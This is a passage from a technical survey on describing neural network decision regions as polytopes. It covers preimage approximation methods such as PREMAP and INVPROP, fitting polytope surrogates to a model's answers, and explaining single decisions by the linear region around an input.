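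This count changes in jumps, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow. PREMAP replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with the smooth function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the minimum with a smooth approximation. For a piece of volume V, the quantity to maximise is

(V/N) Σⱼ σ(−log Σₖ exp(−Lₖ(xⱼ)))

The inner sum runs over the rival classes and the outer sum over the random points. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an unlucky sample can lead to a poor choice of αs, and therefore a smaller polytope, but it cannot put a wrong input into an under-approximation.

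After a ReLU split, PREMAP can also adjust a coefficient β ≥ 0 for each split unit. On the side where the unit's z is at most 0, it can add βz to a lower bound on the margin at that layer. This term is never positive there, so the bound stays valid. Adding it changes the weights that PREMAP carries back to earlier layers, which can improve the bound in terms of the input. In tests on images of digits, this improved the under-approximations but barely changed the over-approximations.

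Zhang and colleagues prove that a split never reduces the volume of an under-approximation, leaving aside the random optimisation. If ReLU splitting continues until no unstable units remain, the bounds equal the network's margins and the description is exact. This takes exponentially many splits in the worst case, but stopping at any point still gives a valid approximation.

### How much shorter and faster it is

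Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP, using input splitting, with Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on two tasks. For parking, they used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and averaged the results over the four lots. The other task used VCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its nine networks, each with 21 hidden units, receive the relative altitude of two aircraft, their climb rates and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The target coverage was 0.90 for approximations from below and 1.10 for approximations from above.

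| Task | Method | Polytopes (average) | Seconds (average) | Coverage (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Exact | 13 | 3,175 | 1 |
| Parking | PREMAP, under | 4 | 1.1 | 0.945 |
| Parking | PREMAP, over | 4 | 1.1 | 1.081 |
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 6,363 | 1 |
| VCAS | PREMAP, under | 15 | 10.8 | 0.908 |
| VCAS | PREMAP, over | 1 | 1.0 | 1.041 |

For under-approximations, PREMAP was about 2,800 times faster on parking and 590 times faster on VCAS. It used less than a third as many polytopes for parking and about a ninth as many for VCAS, but left out 5 to 10 per cent of the region.

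The speedup probably reflects the slowness of the baseline as much as the value of approximating. By the earlier formula, twenty units with two inputs produce at most 211 linear regions, yet a method that works backwards through the layer may have to consider 2²⁰ patterns. The VCAS test fixed one of the four inputs, so 21 units could produce at most 1,562 regions. A forward enumeration such as Balestriero and LeCun's visits only regions that exist, so it would be a stronger baseline for networks this small. The reduction in the number of polytopes doesn't depend on the baseline's speed.

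The single polytope for VCAS means that the region fills about 96 per cent of a convex shape. This result depends on the class, since one of the networks needed 191 polytopes to over-approximate the region for another of the nine possible advisories.

### INVPROP

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) over-approximates the region of inputs that get a given class. Its algorithm, INVPROP, takes a direction v in the input space and computes a lower bound s on v·x over that region. The whole region then lies in the halfspace v·x ≥ s, even if s is below the exact minimum. Repeating this for many directions gives a convex polytope that contains the region.

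INVPROP finds a lower bound on s, the minimum of v·x over the region, by using the condition that x must get the class. Suppose this condition is f(x) ≥ 0, and let γ ≥ 0. For every x in the region, v·x − γf(x) is at most v·x, so the minimum of v·x − γf(x) over the entire box is at most s. Linear relaxation can bound this minimum from below, and INVPROP adjusts γ to raise the bound.

INVPROP also uses the condition to narrow the ranges of the hidden units. Its ranges need to hold only for inputs that get the class, whereas PREMAP's must hold for every input in a piece. In the two-unit network, "yes" means that the outputs of the two units sum to at most 1. Neither output can be negative, so each is at most 1, and so is each unit's z. The ranges shrink from [−3, 3] to [−1, 1]. With the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1), INVPROP then gives −1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which is the exact strip as a single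 polytope. PREMAP's first over-approximation of the same network had a coverage of 1.4.

In deeper networks, narrowing the range in one layer can help narrow the ranges in earlier and later layers, so INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly. Kotha and colleagues tested it on a simple controller, looking for the states that would lead to an obstacle ten steps later. With 40 directions, INVPROP reached a coverage of 1.46 in 18 seconds, while an earlier method, ReBreach-LP, reached 4,021 in 43 seconds. Repeated tightening alone reduced the volume by about four orders of magnitude.

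A convex polytope fits badly around a region that isn't convex. In another test, the region was the set of points in a plane that a network treated as familiar. One INVPROP polytope had a coverage of 4.39. Solving the minimisation exactly for each direction took 1,562 seconds and only reduced this to 1.47. Taking the union of four INVPROP polytopes, one for each quadrant of the plane, reduced it to 1.14 in 12 seconds.

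On the parking task, INVPROP's over-approximations were slightly tighter than PREMAP's (average coverage of 1.059 against 1.081) and faster to compute (0.8 seconds against 1.1). The difference in coverage means little, because PREMAP stops once its coverage falls below 1.10. To obtain under-approximations from INVPROP, Zhang and colleagues over-approximated the inputs that fail each condition and removed them from the box. This was slower than PREMAP (2.4 seconds against 1.1) and covered less of the region (0.909 against 0.945). The result also describes the region by what lies outside it, which is less convenient than a list of polytopes.

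Zhang and colleagues also ran a newer version of INVPROP on three larger controllers. It produced a tighter over-approximation than PREMAP on only one of them, and took about 39 times as long to do so. INVPROP's computation grows with the square of the number of layers if it tightens all of them, while PREMAP's grows linearly. Choosing directions for INVPROP is also difficult when there are many features. Kotha and colleagues expect it to work best in that case with two directions per feature, which produces a box without the slanted faces that distinguish polytopes from box rules. The two algorithms could be combined, since PREMAP's splits and INVPROP's narrower ranges address different sources of error.

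### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for an under-approximation applies to every point in every polytope, but only within the original box. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the software rounds its numbers.

The coverage figures have no such guarantee, because PREMAP usually estimates the volumes of both the approximation and the true region from random points. In one test on an image of a digit, its two polytopes covered an estimated 100 per cent of the allowed changes to the image. This doesn't prove that the network classifies every changed image correctly, because the sample could have missed a small region of errors.

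The distinction also matters when PREMAP checks whether at least a given share of inputs is assigned a particular class. The soundness proof for these checks uses the exact volume of the under-approximation, but the published algorithm compares an estimate with the threshold. In two of the three checks that Zhang and colleagues report, the result was 90.0 per cent against a threshold of 90 per cent, so a small sampling error could change the answer. Computing the exact volumes would remove the doubt, but this takes much more computation as the number of features grows.

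### Later work

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, address some of these problems with PREMAP2. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling the random points. With 2,000 points, the 90 per cent intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most of their tests. PREMAP2 also draws more points when a piece has too few, whereas PREMAP draws its points only once, so each split leaves fewer in every piece. Users can weight the points so that coverage reflects how common each kind of input is, but the estimate becomes unreliable if a few points carry most of the weight.

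PREMAP2 is also faster, mainly because it chooses better units to split. It favours those whose lines add the most error to the final bound, whereas PREMAP chooses units only for an even division. PREMAP2 also skips some slow calculations. It can drop a piece from an under-approximation if none of the random points in it get the class, and keep the whole piece in an over-approximation if all of them do. The guarantee still holds because an under-approximation can leave out points that get the class, and an over-approximation can include points that don't.

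Björklund and colleagues ran both versions with ReLU splitting on the parking and VCAS tasks. For under-approximations on parking, the average time fell from 0.94 to 0.21 seconds, coverage rose from 0.915 to 1.000, and the number of pieces fell from 10 or 11 to about 4. On VCAS, the average time fell from 3.85 to 0.80 seconds, coverage rose from 0.905 to 0.964, and the number of pieces fell from 31 to 7. On the familiar-inputs network that Kotha and colleagues had used, PREMAP2 produced an over-approximation with a coverage of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds and an under-approximation with a coverage of 0.9 in 6.9 seconds, so most inputs were either certainly familiar or certainly not.

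*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* adapts such approximations to train networks that certify which states of a system are safe. It lists approximate regions where a certificate fails and uses them to guide further training.

Even with these improvements, a strict guarantee can require a long description. In tests reported in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), PREMAP took over 650 seconds to produce more than 1,000 polytopes for an aircraft controller, and they covered only 78.7 per cent of the region. The paper's method, RF-ProVe, trains a random forest on the network's answers and keeps leaves that appear to contain only the chosen class. This gives a shorter description, but the guarantee is only probabilistic and the description includes a few wrong inputs, less than 0.5 per cent in the paper's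 tests.

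## How can polytopes be fitted to a trained model without a guarantee?

A description that only has to match a model on a finite set of points can be much shorter than one that must match it everywhere. One method compresses a network until its units represent the polytopes and their faces. Another uses the model to label many inputs, then fits polytopes to those labels, which works even when the model's weights are secret. In general, a perfect match on the chosen points does not guarantee a match on the inputs between them.

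### Compressing a network into polytopes

Lee, Mammadov and Ye (2024), in *Defining Neural Network Architecture through Polytope Structures of Dataset*, train networks with two hidden layers that can be read directly as polytopes. Each first-layer unit tests one inequality, and each second-layer unit combines several of them into a polytope. The second-layer unit j outputs ReLU(Tⱼ(x)), where

Tⱼ(x) = λ + Σₖ vⱼₖ ReLU(wⱼₖ·x + bⱼₖ), with λ > 0 and every vⱼₖ < 0

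Because every vⱼₖ is negative, Tⱼ equals λ when all of its first-layer units are off, and is smaller otherwise. The inputs with Tⱼ(x) = λ are therefore those that satisfy wⱼₖ·x + bⱼₖ ≤ 0 for every k, which is a polytope with at most one face per unit. The output of the whole network is

N(x) = −λ/2 + Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(Tⱼ(x)), with every aⱼ equal to +1 or −1

Suppose that at every training point, each second-layer unit outputs either 0 or λ. If a training point lies in p of the polytopes with aⱼ = +1 and q of those with aⱼ = −1, then N(x) = λ(p − q − ½), which is positive exactly when p > q. Lee and colleagues call a collection of polytopes a polytope-basis cover if every point of the class lies in more "plus" polytopes than "minus" polytopes and no other point does.

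The negative signs come from the choice of starting weights. Training by very small gradient steps leaves v² − ‖w‖² − b² unchanged for each unit. If this quantity starts positive, v can never reach zero, so v keeps its initial sign.

The all-or-nothing condition is harder to meet. The two-unit network from earlier already has the right signs, since its score is f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Its "yes" region is the strip −1 < x₁ − x₂ < 1, but f equals 1 only on the line x₁ = x₂, so the polytope we would read off is just that line. To get the strip, the units must switch on at its edges and the score must drop steeply beyond them, as in 1 − M·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) − M·ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1) with a large M. Lee and colleagues push a network towards this form with a loop:

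1. Train the network for 1,000 gradient steps.
2. In each polytope, look for redundant units. A unit is redundant if some other unit is on for every training point that switches it on. Remove at most one, choosing the candidate with the smallest |v|·‖w‖.
3. If a training point has a Tⱼ strictly between 0 and λ, take the units that are on for that point and multiply their v, w and b by a constant above 1. This leaves each unit's boundary in place but makes Tⱼ fall faster beyond it.
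4. Return to step 1. After the last round of training, repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such training points remain.

The published pseudocode reverses the condition in step 2, so it would mark the more useful unit of each pair for removal. The accompanying explanation matches the version given here.

Lee and colleagues tried this on the "swiss roll", a standard test in which two classes spiral around each other in the plane. A network with 16 polytopes of 20 units each shrank from 320 inequalities to 72, but kept all 16 polytopes. They also propose building the cover one polytope at a time. The first polytope encloses every point of one class, the second encloses the points of the other class that fell inside the first, and so on. This took four polytopes and 17 inequalities. But this method uses only the training data, so it doesn't explain an existing network.

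### Covers for three image collections

Lee and colleagues then computed covers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with 3,072 numbers per photograph). For each class, they looked for the smallest polytope that separated it from the other nine with 99.99 per cent accuracy on the training and test images together. For MNIST, this allows at most seven errors in 70,000 images. If a class needed 30 or more faces, they subtracted a second polytope from the first. They did the same for each class's complement (the other nine classes together). The table shows the number of faces, where "9+3" means a polytope with nine faces minus one with three.

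| Class | MNIST, class | MNIST, complement | Fashion-MNIST, class | Fashion-MNIST, complement | CIFAR10, class | CIFAR10, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 9+3 | 16 | 29+3 | 29 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 19 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 9+5 | 22 | 23+3 | 27+3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 9+3 | 11 | 24+4 | 26 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 9+6 | 20 | 19 | 26+4 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 16+3 | 17 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 9+7 | 28 | 21 | 13 |
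| 7 | 8 | 4 | 9+1 | 6 | 21 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 20+4 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 21 | 8 |

A single polytope was enough in 47 of the 60 cases, and the other 13 took two. The results partly fit how the classes look. In Fashion-MNIST, trousers (class 1) look unlike the other classes and need only four faces. Classes 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 are upper-body garments that look alike, and each takes two polytopes.

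These descriptions are longer without subtractions, though. An input lies outside a polytope with b faces if it violates any one of b inequalities, so subtracting that polytope from another leaves b overlapping polytopes. Class 6 of Fashion-MNIST becomes a union of seven polytopes with ten inequalities each.

A more serious limitation is that the covers are fitted to the images and not to a region of the input space. For example, the digit "0" has two descriptions. The first is a single polytope with four faces. The second comes from the complement's polytope, and classifies an image as a "0" if it violates at least one of three inequalities. Each makes at most seven errors, so they agree on all but at most 14 of the 70,000 images. But they describe different regions, because the first is convex and the second is not. If the hyperplanes are in general position, the first region is one of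 the 16 parts into which four hyperplanes cut the space, while the second is seven of the eight parts made by three. Both descriptions fit the images because real images occupy so little of the space.

The 99.99 per cent also measures accuracy, not fidelity, because Lee and colleagues compared the covers with the true labels. They included the test images when fitting the covers, so the figure does not measure accuracy on new images. The network behind each cover has a special form and changes during compression. The results therefore describe how the images are arranged, not how any classifier already in use divides the space.

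The existence of a separating polytope shows little even about the images, because points in a space with many dimensions are easy to separate, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They tested this by replacing some of the images in class 1 with random images from other classes and counting the faces a single polytope then needed, this time at 99.9 per cent accuracy. With 90 per cent replaced, the "class" is a random sample of the whole collection.

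| Share of the class replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 5.2 | 29.2 | 46.6 | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 4.6 | 39.0 | 57.4 | 77.0 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR10 | 12 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 35.6 |

One polytope can thus separate even a meaningless class, but a real class needs fewer faces. The difference is large for MNIST (3 faces against 52) but only threefold for CIFAR10 (12 against 36), so the CIFAR10 counts are weaker evidence of a simple structure. Each CIFAR10 face is an inequality with 3,073 adjustable numbers, so the 19 faces for class 1 in the earlier table have 58,387 in all, about one for each of the 60,000 images. The four faces for the MNIST digit "0" have only 3,140, for 70,000 images.

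The MNIST faces also seem to be fairly stable. When Lee and colleagues ran the method twice on "0" with small starting weights, each face from one run had a clear counterpart in the other. The match was slightly weaker for the eight faces of "8". Lee and colleagues have no proof that the face counts are the smallest possible, so the counts are upper limits on the minimum.

### A cover for an ordinary network

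Lee and colleagues do have one algorithm that explains an ordinary trained network without changing it, provided the network has a single hidden layer. It splits the score into f = A − B. A contains the hidden units with positive output weights, and B contains those with negative output weights, with the signs reversed. (Each also gets half of the constant.) Both functions are convex. For any threshold c, the algorithm defines two convex polytopes:

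- P, where B(x) < c
- Q, where A(x) < c

The score is positive for an input in P but not in Q, where B(x) < c ≤ A(x), and negative for an input in Q but not in P, where A(x) < c ≤ B(x). An input in both or neither adds nothing to the count. The algorithm starts with no polytopes. It repeatedly picks a training point that the cover classifies differently from the network and adds the pair P and Q for a threshold c halfway between A and B at that point. It stops when the cover matches the network on all the training data.

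Lee and colleagues claim only that match, but the construction also guarantees that the network's score is positive at every input that lies in more P polytopes than Q polytopes, even far from the data. For at least one threshold, such an input lies in P and not in Q, so its score must be positive. The cover is therefore a sound under-approximation of the "yes" region, although nothing guarantees how much of the region it fills.

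The drawback is that the resulting description is long. For a swiss-roll network with 50 hidden units, the algorithm produced 68 polytopes, and it doesn't count their faces. The polytopes could have a great many faces, because a sum of ReLUs with positive weights equals the largest of the sums over all subsets of its units. With p units in A, the condition A(x) < c can therefore require up to 2ᵖ inequalities.

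### Why fitting to answers is hard

If the weights are unavailable, we can still choose inputs, record the class the model predicts for each, and look for polytopes that reproduce those predictions. Most methods for this come from research on classifying or clustering data. Using them with the model's predictions in place of the true labels produces a surrogate for the model.

*PLUME* (Shah, Sastry and Manwani, 2019) defines the simplest version of the problem. A set of positive points and a set of negative points are K-polyhedral separable if there are K linear inequalities, wₖ·x + bₖ ≥ 0, such that every positive point satisfies all of them and every negative point violates at least one. Equivalently, the smallest of the K values wₖ·x + bₖ is at least 0 for every positive point and below 0 for every negative point.

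The positive points are easy to handle because each must satisfy every inequality. A negative point only has to violate one, and we don't know in advance which. If we did, we could find each inequality separately by solving an ordinary linear separation problem. With three inequalities and 100 negative points, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign the negative points to inequalities.

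This freedom makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of two solutions is also a solution, which is why standard methods can find the best one reliably. Suppose the data have one feature, x, with a positive point at 0 and negative points at −2 and 2. The pair of inequalities (x + 1 ≥ 0, 1 − x ≥ 0) separates the positive point from the negative ones, and so does the same pair in the opposite order, (1 − x ≥ 0, x + 1 ≥ 0). Averaging the two pairs term by term gives (1 ≥ 0, 1 ≥ 0), which every point satisfies. A method that improves its inequalities in small steps can therefore get stuck between good solutions, and its result depends on where it starts.

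When fitting a union of several polytopes, we also don't know which polytope should contain each positive point. Each positive point must satisfy all the inequalities of at least one polytope, and each negative point must violate at least one inequality of every polytope.

Shah and colleagues review several earlier attempts at the single-polytope problem. Astorino and Gaudioso (2002) listed the possible assignments for the misclassified negative points and solved a linear program for each, which quickly becomes too slow. Dundar and colleagues (2008) assumed that some negative points are known for each inequality, which is rarely true in practice.

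PLUME divides each point among the inequalities. The point's share for inequality k is proportional to e^(−γhₖ), where hₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ and γ is a positive constant. The largest share goes to the inequality that the point violates most or, if it violates none, the one it comes closest to violating. The algorithm alternates between computing the shares from the current inequalities and adjusting the inequalities with the shares fixed. The second step is a convex problem, but the whole procedure is not. The user must also choose K in advance.

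### Tangents at boundary points

The rule-extraction method HYPINV gets its inequalities from the model's decision boundary instead of searching for them among all possible hyperplanes. It is based on network inversion, which means finding an input that produces a chosen output (Saad and Wunsch, 2006, *Neural network explanation using inversion*). According to *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022), HYPINV starts at a training point and follows the network's gradient until it reaches the boundary. The gradient there is perpendicular to the boundary, so it defines a tangent hyperplane, which becomes one condition in a rule.

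Saad and Wunsch classify HYPINV as a black-box method. But following gradients requires more than the network's outputs, unless one estimates the gradients from many extra queries. They also present an inversion method that uses an evolutionary algorithm, which can search using outputs alone.

If we know the boundary point closest to an input, we can find the tangent hyperplane there without a gradient. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from an input x to the closest point w on a smooth boundary is perpendicular to the boundary at w. This is because the ball centred on x with radius ‖x − w‖ just touches the boundary at w, so the two share a tangent hyperplane. The halfspace on the side away from x is the set of inputs y with (w − x)·(y − w) ≥ 0. Some services supply such closest points as explanations, for example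 by telling a refused applicant the smallest change that would lead to approval. Yousefzadeh (2019), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods*, calls inputs on the boundary "flip points" and finds the closest one by solving an optimisation problem.

When the "yes" region is convex, every tangent halfspace contains all of it, so their intersection is an over-approximation. If the region is a circle, four evenly spaced tangents form a square around it with a coverage of 1.27. Eight tangents reduce this to 1.05 and sixteen to 1.01, so each doubling cuts the excess to about a quarter. Dissanayake and Dutta prove a general version of this result for convex regions with smooth boundaries. With n random queries in d dimensions and evenly spread inputs, the expected share of inputs on which the polytope and the model disagree shrinks at a rate of n^(−2/(d−1)).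 At that rate, cutting the disagreement to a quarter takes twice as many queries in two dimensions, but 1,024 times as many in eleven.

Regions that are not convex cause a different problem, because requiring every tangent condition at once can exclude points that belong to the region. In the loan example, Ben earns $30,000 and owes $10,000, and the closest point at which the bank would approve him is at a debt of $5,000. The tangent there gives the condition "debt ≤ $5,000". This holds for part of the approval region, but it would wrongly exclude Ana, who is approved with a debt of $18,000.

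The conditions must therefore go into different polytopes, and the tangents alone don't show how to group them. One solution is to give each sampled input a string of bits, one for each hyperplane, as in the argument about threshold networks, and then find a short OR of ANDs over the bits that reproduces the model's answers. For the loan model's four lines, the two original lists are such a formula.

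If the "no" region is convex, we can describe it as an intersection of half-spaces and take the "yes" region to be everything else. According to Dissanayake and Dutta, this takes more queries when the service explains only refusals, because refused queries start inside the convex region. Queries from inside can spread apart as they move to the boundary, while queries from outside move closer together, so covering the boundary evenly from inside requires a denser set of queries.

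Saad and Wunsch report that HYPINV can reach any desired fidelity if the user accepts a more complex set of rules.

### Training a surrogate made of polytopes

The disjunctive normal network of Sajjadi and colleagues adjusts all the inequalities of all the polytopes together. They designed it to learn from true labels, but it can learn from a model's answers in the same way. It starts from the OR of ANDs and makes each part smooth so that gradient descent can train it:

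- Each test wᵢⱼ·x + bᵢⱼ ≥ 0 becomes a sigmoid, σᵢⱼ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(wᵢⱼ·x + bᵢⱼ))), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals ½ on the boundary.
- Each AND becomes a product, which is close to 1 only if all of its factors are.
- The OR becomes 1 minus the product of (1 − AND), because an OR is false only when all of its parts are.

The complete formula is

f(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − Πⱼ σᵢⱼ(x))

When the weights come from the loan model's own inequalities, Ana's values for the high-income list are 10 and 4. The sigmoids turn these into almost 1 and 0.98, so their product is 0.98. Her debt makes the low-debt product nearly 0, so f is about 0.98. For Ben, the high-income product is almost 0 and the low-debt product is 0.007, so f is about 0.007.

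Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of (y − f(x))² over the sampled inputs, where y is 1 if the model classifies x as positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is not convex, so the result depends on the starting weights. To choose them, Sajjadi and colleagues group the positive points into N clusters and the negative points into M clusters. They place a hyperplane between each positive cluster and each negative one, halfway between the two centres and perpendicular to the line joining them. This gives N polytopes with M inequalities each, and each polytope initially separates one positive cluster from all the negative ones. Training can then move any of the hyperplanes, so a poor clustering does less harm than it would if each hyperplane were fitted separately.

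We obtain the polytopes by replacing each sigmoid with the inequality it came from, but the result can differ from the smooth network. At a point where two faces of a polytope meet, both sigmoids equal ½ and their product is only ¼, so the network can output "no" at a point that belongs to the polytope. The network can also output "yes" for an input outside every polytope. If the input narrowly misses two polytopes and each product is 0.45, the network computes 1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70. Multiplying all the weights and constants by a large number reduces both errors, because it makes the sigmoids steeper without moving the hyperplanes. If each of the two near misses comes from a single violated inequality, a factor of 20 reduces the 0.70 to about 0.04. Some difference can remain, so the fidelity to report is that of the polytopes, not the smooth network.

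Sajjadi and colleagues compared their network with support vector machines and random forests on 16 classification problems, and it was the most accurate on 11. This suggests that modest numbers of polytopes can fit many real datasets. But the comparison measured accuracy against true labels, so it doesn't show how closely such a network can reproduce another model's predictions.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a surrogate can be trained and tested on unlimited data, because the model can label any new input we draw. If the surrogate agrees with the model on all of 3,000 new random inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on less than 0.1 per cent of inputs from the same distribution. This doesn't show where the errors occur. If the weights are available, a solver can also check each fitted polytope, as described earlier.

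### Choosing halfspaces by integer programming

We can also treat the choices as yes-or-no decisions instead of smoothing them. Lawless and Günlük (2022) do this in *Cluster Explanation via Polyhedral Descriptions* to explain clusters, the groups an algorithm has found in unlabelled data. They build one polytope around each cluster. Replacing the cluster labels with a model's predicted classes would give one polytope per class.

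They begin with a set of candidate halfspaces, limited to a few features and small whole-number weights to keep the inequalities readable. For each class, a variable z_h is 1 if the polytope uses halfspace h and 0 if it doesn't. Another variable, ξᵢ, is 1 if the description is allowed to be wrong about point i. The requirement that a point outside the class violate at least one inequality then becomes

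ξᵢ + Σ z_h ≥ 1, summing over the halfspaces h that exclude point i

This turns the OR into a sum. A second constraint sets ξᵢ to 1 if any chosen halfspace excludes a point that belongs to the class, and a third limits the total number of errors. Under these constraints, the program minimises the complexity of the description, counting each halfspace as the number of features it uses plus one. The problem is still difficult because finding the best yes-or-no values is NP-hard.

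There are also far too many candidates to list. With 23 features, up to three of them per halfspace and weights from −10 to 10, there are about 14 million combinations of weights, each of which can have many different constants. Lawless and Günlük therefore use column generation, which creates candidates only as they are needed:

1. Start with simple one-feature halfspaces, such as a limit at the largest value of a feature in the class.
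2. Solve a relaxed problem in which each z_h can be any number between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, and its solution also gives each constraint a price, which is the amount the total complexity would fall if that constraint were slightly looser.
3. Use the prices to look for a new halfspace that would improve the solution. Its net cost is its own complexity, minus the prices of the outside points it excludes, plus the prices of the class's own points it excludes.
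4. If the net cost is negative, add the halfspace and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.
5. Solve the yes-or-no problem using only the halfspaces collected so far.

For example, a halfspace with two features has a complexity of 3. If it excludes five outside points with a price of 1 each and one of the class's own points with a price of 0.5, its net cost is 3 − 5 + 0.5 = −1.5, so it is worth adding. Finding such a halfspace requires solving a small integer program. If the loop ends because no candidate has a negative net cost, the relaxed problem is solved to optimality. The final description may still not be the best, because step 5 can use only the collected halfspaces. Lawless and Günlük also limited the loop to 300 seconds.

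For large datasets, the method combines nearby points into groups and encloses each group in a box. The program counts a group as correct only if its entire box is on the correct side. This can be too strict for slanted faces. For example, the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) both satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, but their box includes the corner (1, 1), which doesn't.

Lawless and Günlük compared their method with two kinds of decision tree and a method based on typical examples. Theirs was the most accurate or tied for first on all ten datasets. The largest gain was on a dataset of hand movements with ten clusters, where it described 98.1 per cent of the points correctly, compared with 82.5 per cent for the better tree. Slanted faces contributed almost nothing to these results, since polytopes limited to one feature per inequality were just as accurate on nine of the ten datasets.

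The test was also easier than explaining a typical classifier. All the clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, so each cluster lies in its own convex polytope. Lawless, Kalagnanam and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Clustering via Multi-Polytope Machines*, prove that polytopes with unrestricted inequalities can separate such clusters perfectly. The results therefore show that restricted, readable polytopes can approximate regions that were already convex.

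Lawless and colleagues also avoid the assignment problem more simply, by fitting one hyperplane for each pair of clusters. Each hyperplane depends only on the points in its two clusters, so there is no need to decide which inequality should exclude which point. Ten clusters require 45 small integer programs, and each polytope has at most nine faces. This works well only if a single hyperplane can separate each pair.

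Both methods allow only one polytope per group. For a classifier with a non-convex region, such as the loan model, they would either leave out some approved applicants or include some refused ones. Lawless and Günlük suggest allowing several polytopes per cluster as future work, which would again require deciding which polytope each positive point belongs to. Their polytopes can also overlap or leave gaps, so a new input may match the descriptions of two classes or of none.

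## How can one decision be explained by the polytope around it?

A person who has been refused a loan wants an explanation of that one decision. For a ReLU network, this is much easier than describing everything the bank's model would approve. Running the network on the applicant's figures identifies the linear region that contains them, without listing the others.

### "Why?"

Woods and colleagues run the network on the input, record which hidden units are on, and write out the inequalities for that activation pattern and the predicted class. They then remove the redundant inequalities with linear programming. The remaining ones define a polytope that contains the input, and the network assigns every point in it the same class. Re3, the method in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, also explains networks through their linear regions.

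The pruning takes n + K − 1 linear programs for a network with n hidden units and K classes, which is feasible even when the network has far too many regions to list. Woods and colleagues suggest running these programs in parallel. This can delete necessary inequalities when two coincide, as the two units' conditions do in the earlier network whose "yes" region is the strip −1 < x₁ − x₂ < 1. Parallel tests would delete both, and the input (0, 3) would then satisfy the remaining inequalities even though the network classifies it as "no".

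Woods and colleagues also warn that explanations get longer as the network grows, which is true of the unpruned list, but the pruned list should grow much less. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that a linear region has, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. Each on/off condition that survives pruning normally separates the region from one neighbour, so with 13 inputs a region keeps at most 26 conditions on average. This average weights tiny and large regions equally, so the region around a typical input may keep more.

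### Is the explanation minimal?

Woods and colleagues call the pruned list "minimally complete", meaning that it contains just enough information to explain the decision. The list is a minimal description of the polytope, but some of the polytope's faces may have nothing to do with the decision. In the strip network, the explanation for (2, 1.5) is x₁ > x₂ and x₁ − x₂ < 1, plus two limits on the input range. Yet the answer is "yes" on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂. We can't just delete x₁ > x₂, because (0, 3) satisfies all the other conditions and its answer is "no". But we can replace it with x₁ − x₂ > −1, whose boundary is where the answer changes.

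For some networks, the algorithm returns an unnecessary condition. A network with the score 1 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) answers "yes" to every input, but the algorithm still explains its answer to (2, 1.5) with the condition x₁ > x₂.

The linear programs test only whether deleting an inequality would enlarge the polytope, but a minimal explanation requires testing whether deleting it would let in an input of another class. The second test is harder because the enlarged polytope can extend into many other linear regions.

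### "Why not?"

The second algorithm explains why an input did not get another class the user names. It first checks whether the input's linear region contains any inputs of that class. If so, the explanation is the one inequality that separates the two classes in that region. For (2, 1.5) in the strip network, the answer to "why not 'no'?" is that 1 − x₁ + x₂ is positive.

If the region contains no inputs from the other class, the algorithm tries every activation pattern that differs from the original in one unit, then every pattern that differs in two, and so on, until it finds a region that contains some. It then returns the conditions on which the new pattern differs from the original.

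The region with the fewest changed units need not contain the nearest input of the other class. Suppose a network has one input x and the score

f = 1 + ReLU(−1 − x) − 3·ReLU(−2 − x) − ReLU(x − 10)

and answers "yes" if f > 0. The answer is "no" when x is at most −3 or at least 11. From x = 0, the nearest "no" is at −3, but reaching it means switching on two units. Reaching 11 switches on only one, so the algorithm stops there and its explanation is that x is not above 10.

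That explanation is also incomplete. Raising x to 10.5 would satisfy the missing condition, but the output would still be "yes". The algorithm returns the constraints that separate the two linear regions and leaves out the class inequality that applies inside the second one. In this example, the result doesn't distinguish the two outputs, although Woods and colleagues describe it as the minimum set of constraints that does.

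The search can also be slow. With 50 hidden units, there are 50 patterns that differ in one unit, 1,225 that differ in two and 19,600 that differ in three, and checking each one requires solving a linear program. In the worst case, the algorithm checks all 2ⁿ patterns. Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much sooner in practice, but they report no experiments, so the actual running time and the usual length of an explanation are unknown.

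### The nearest input with another answer

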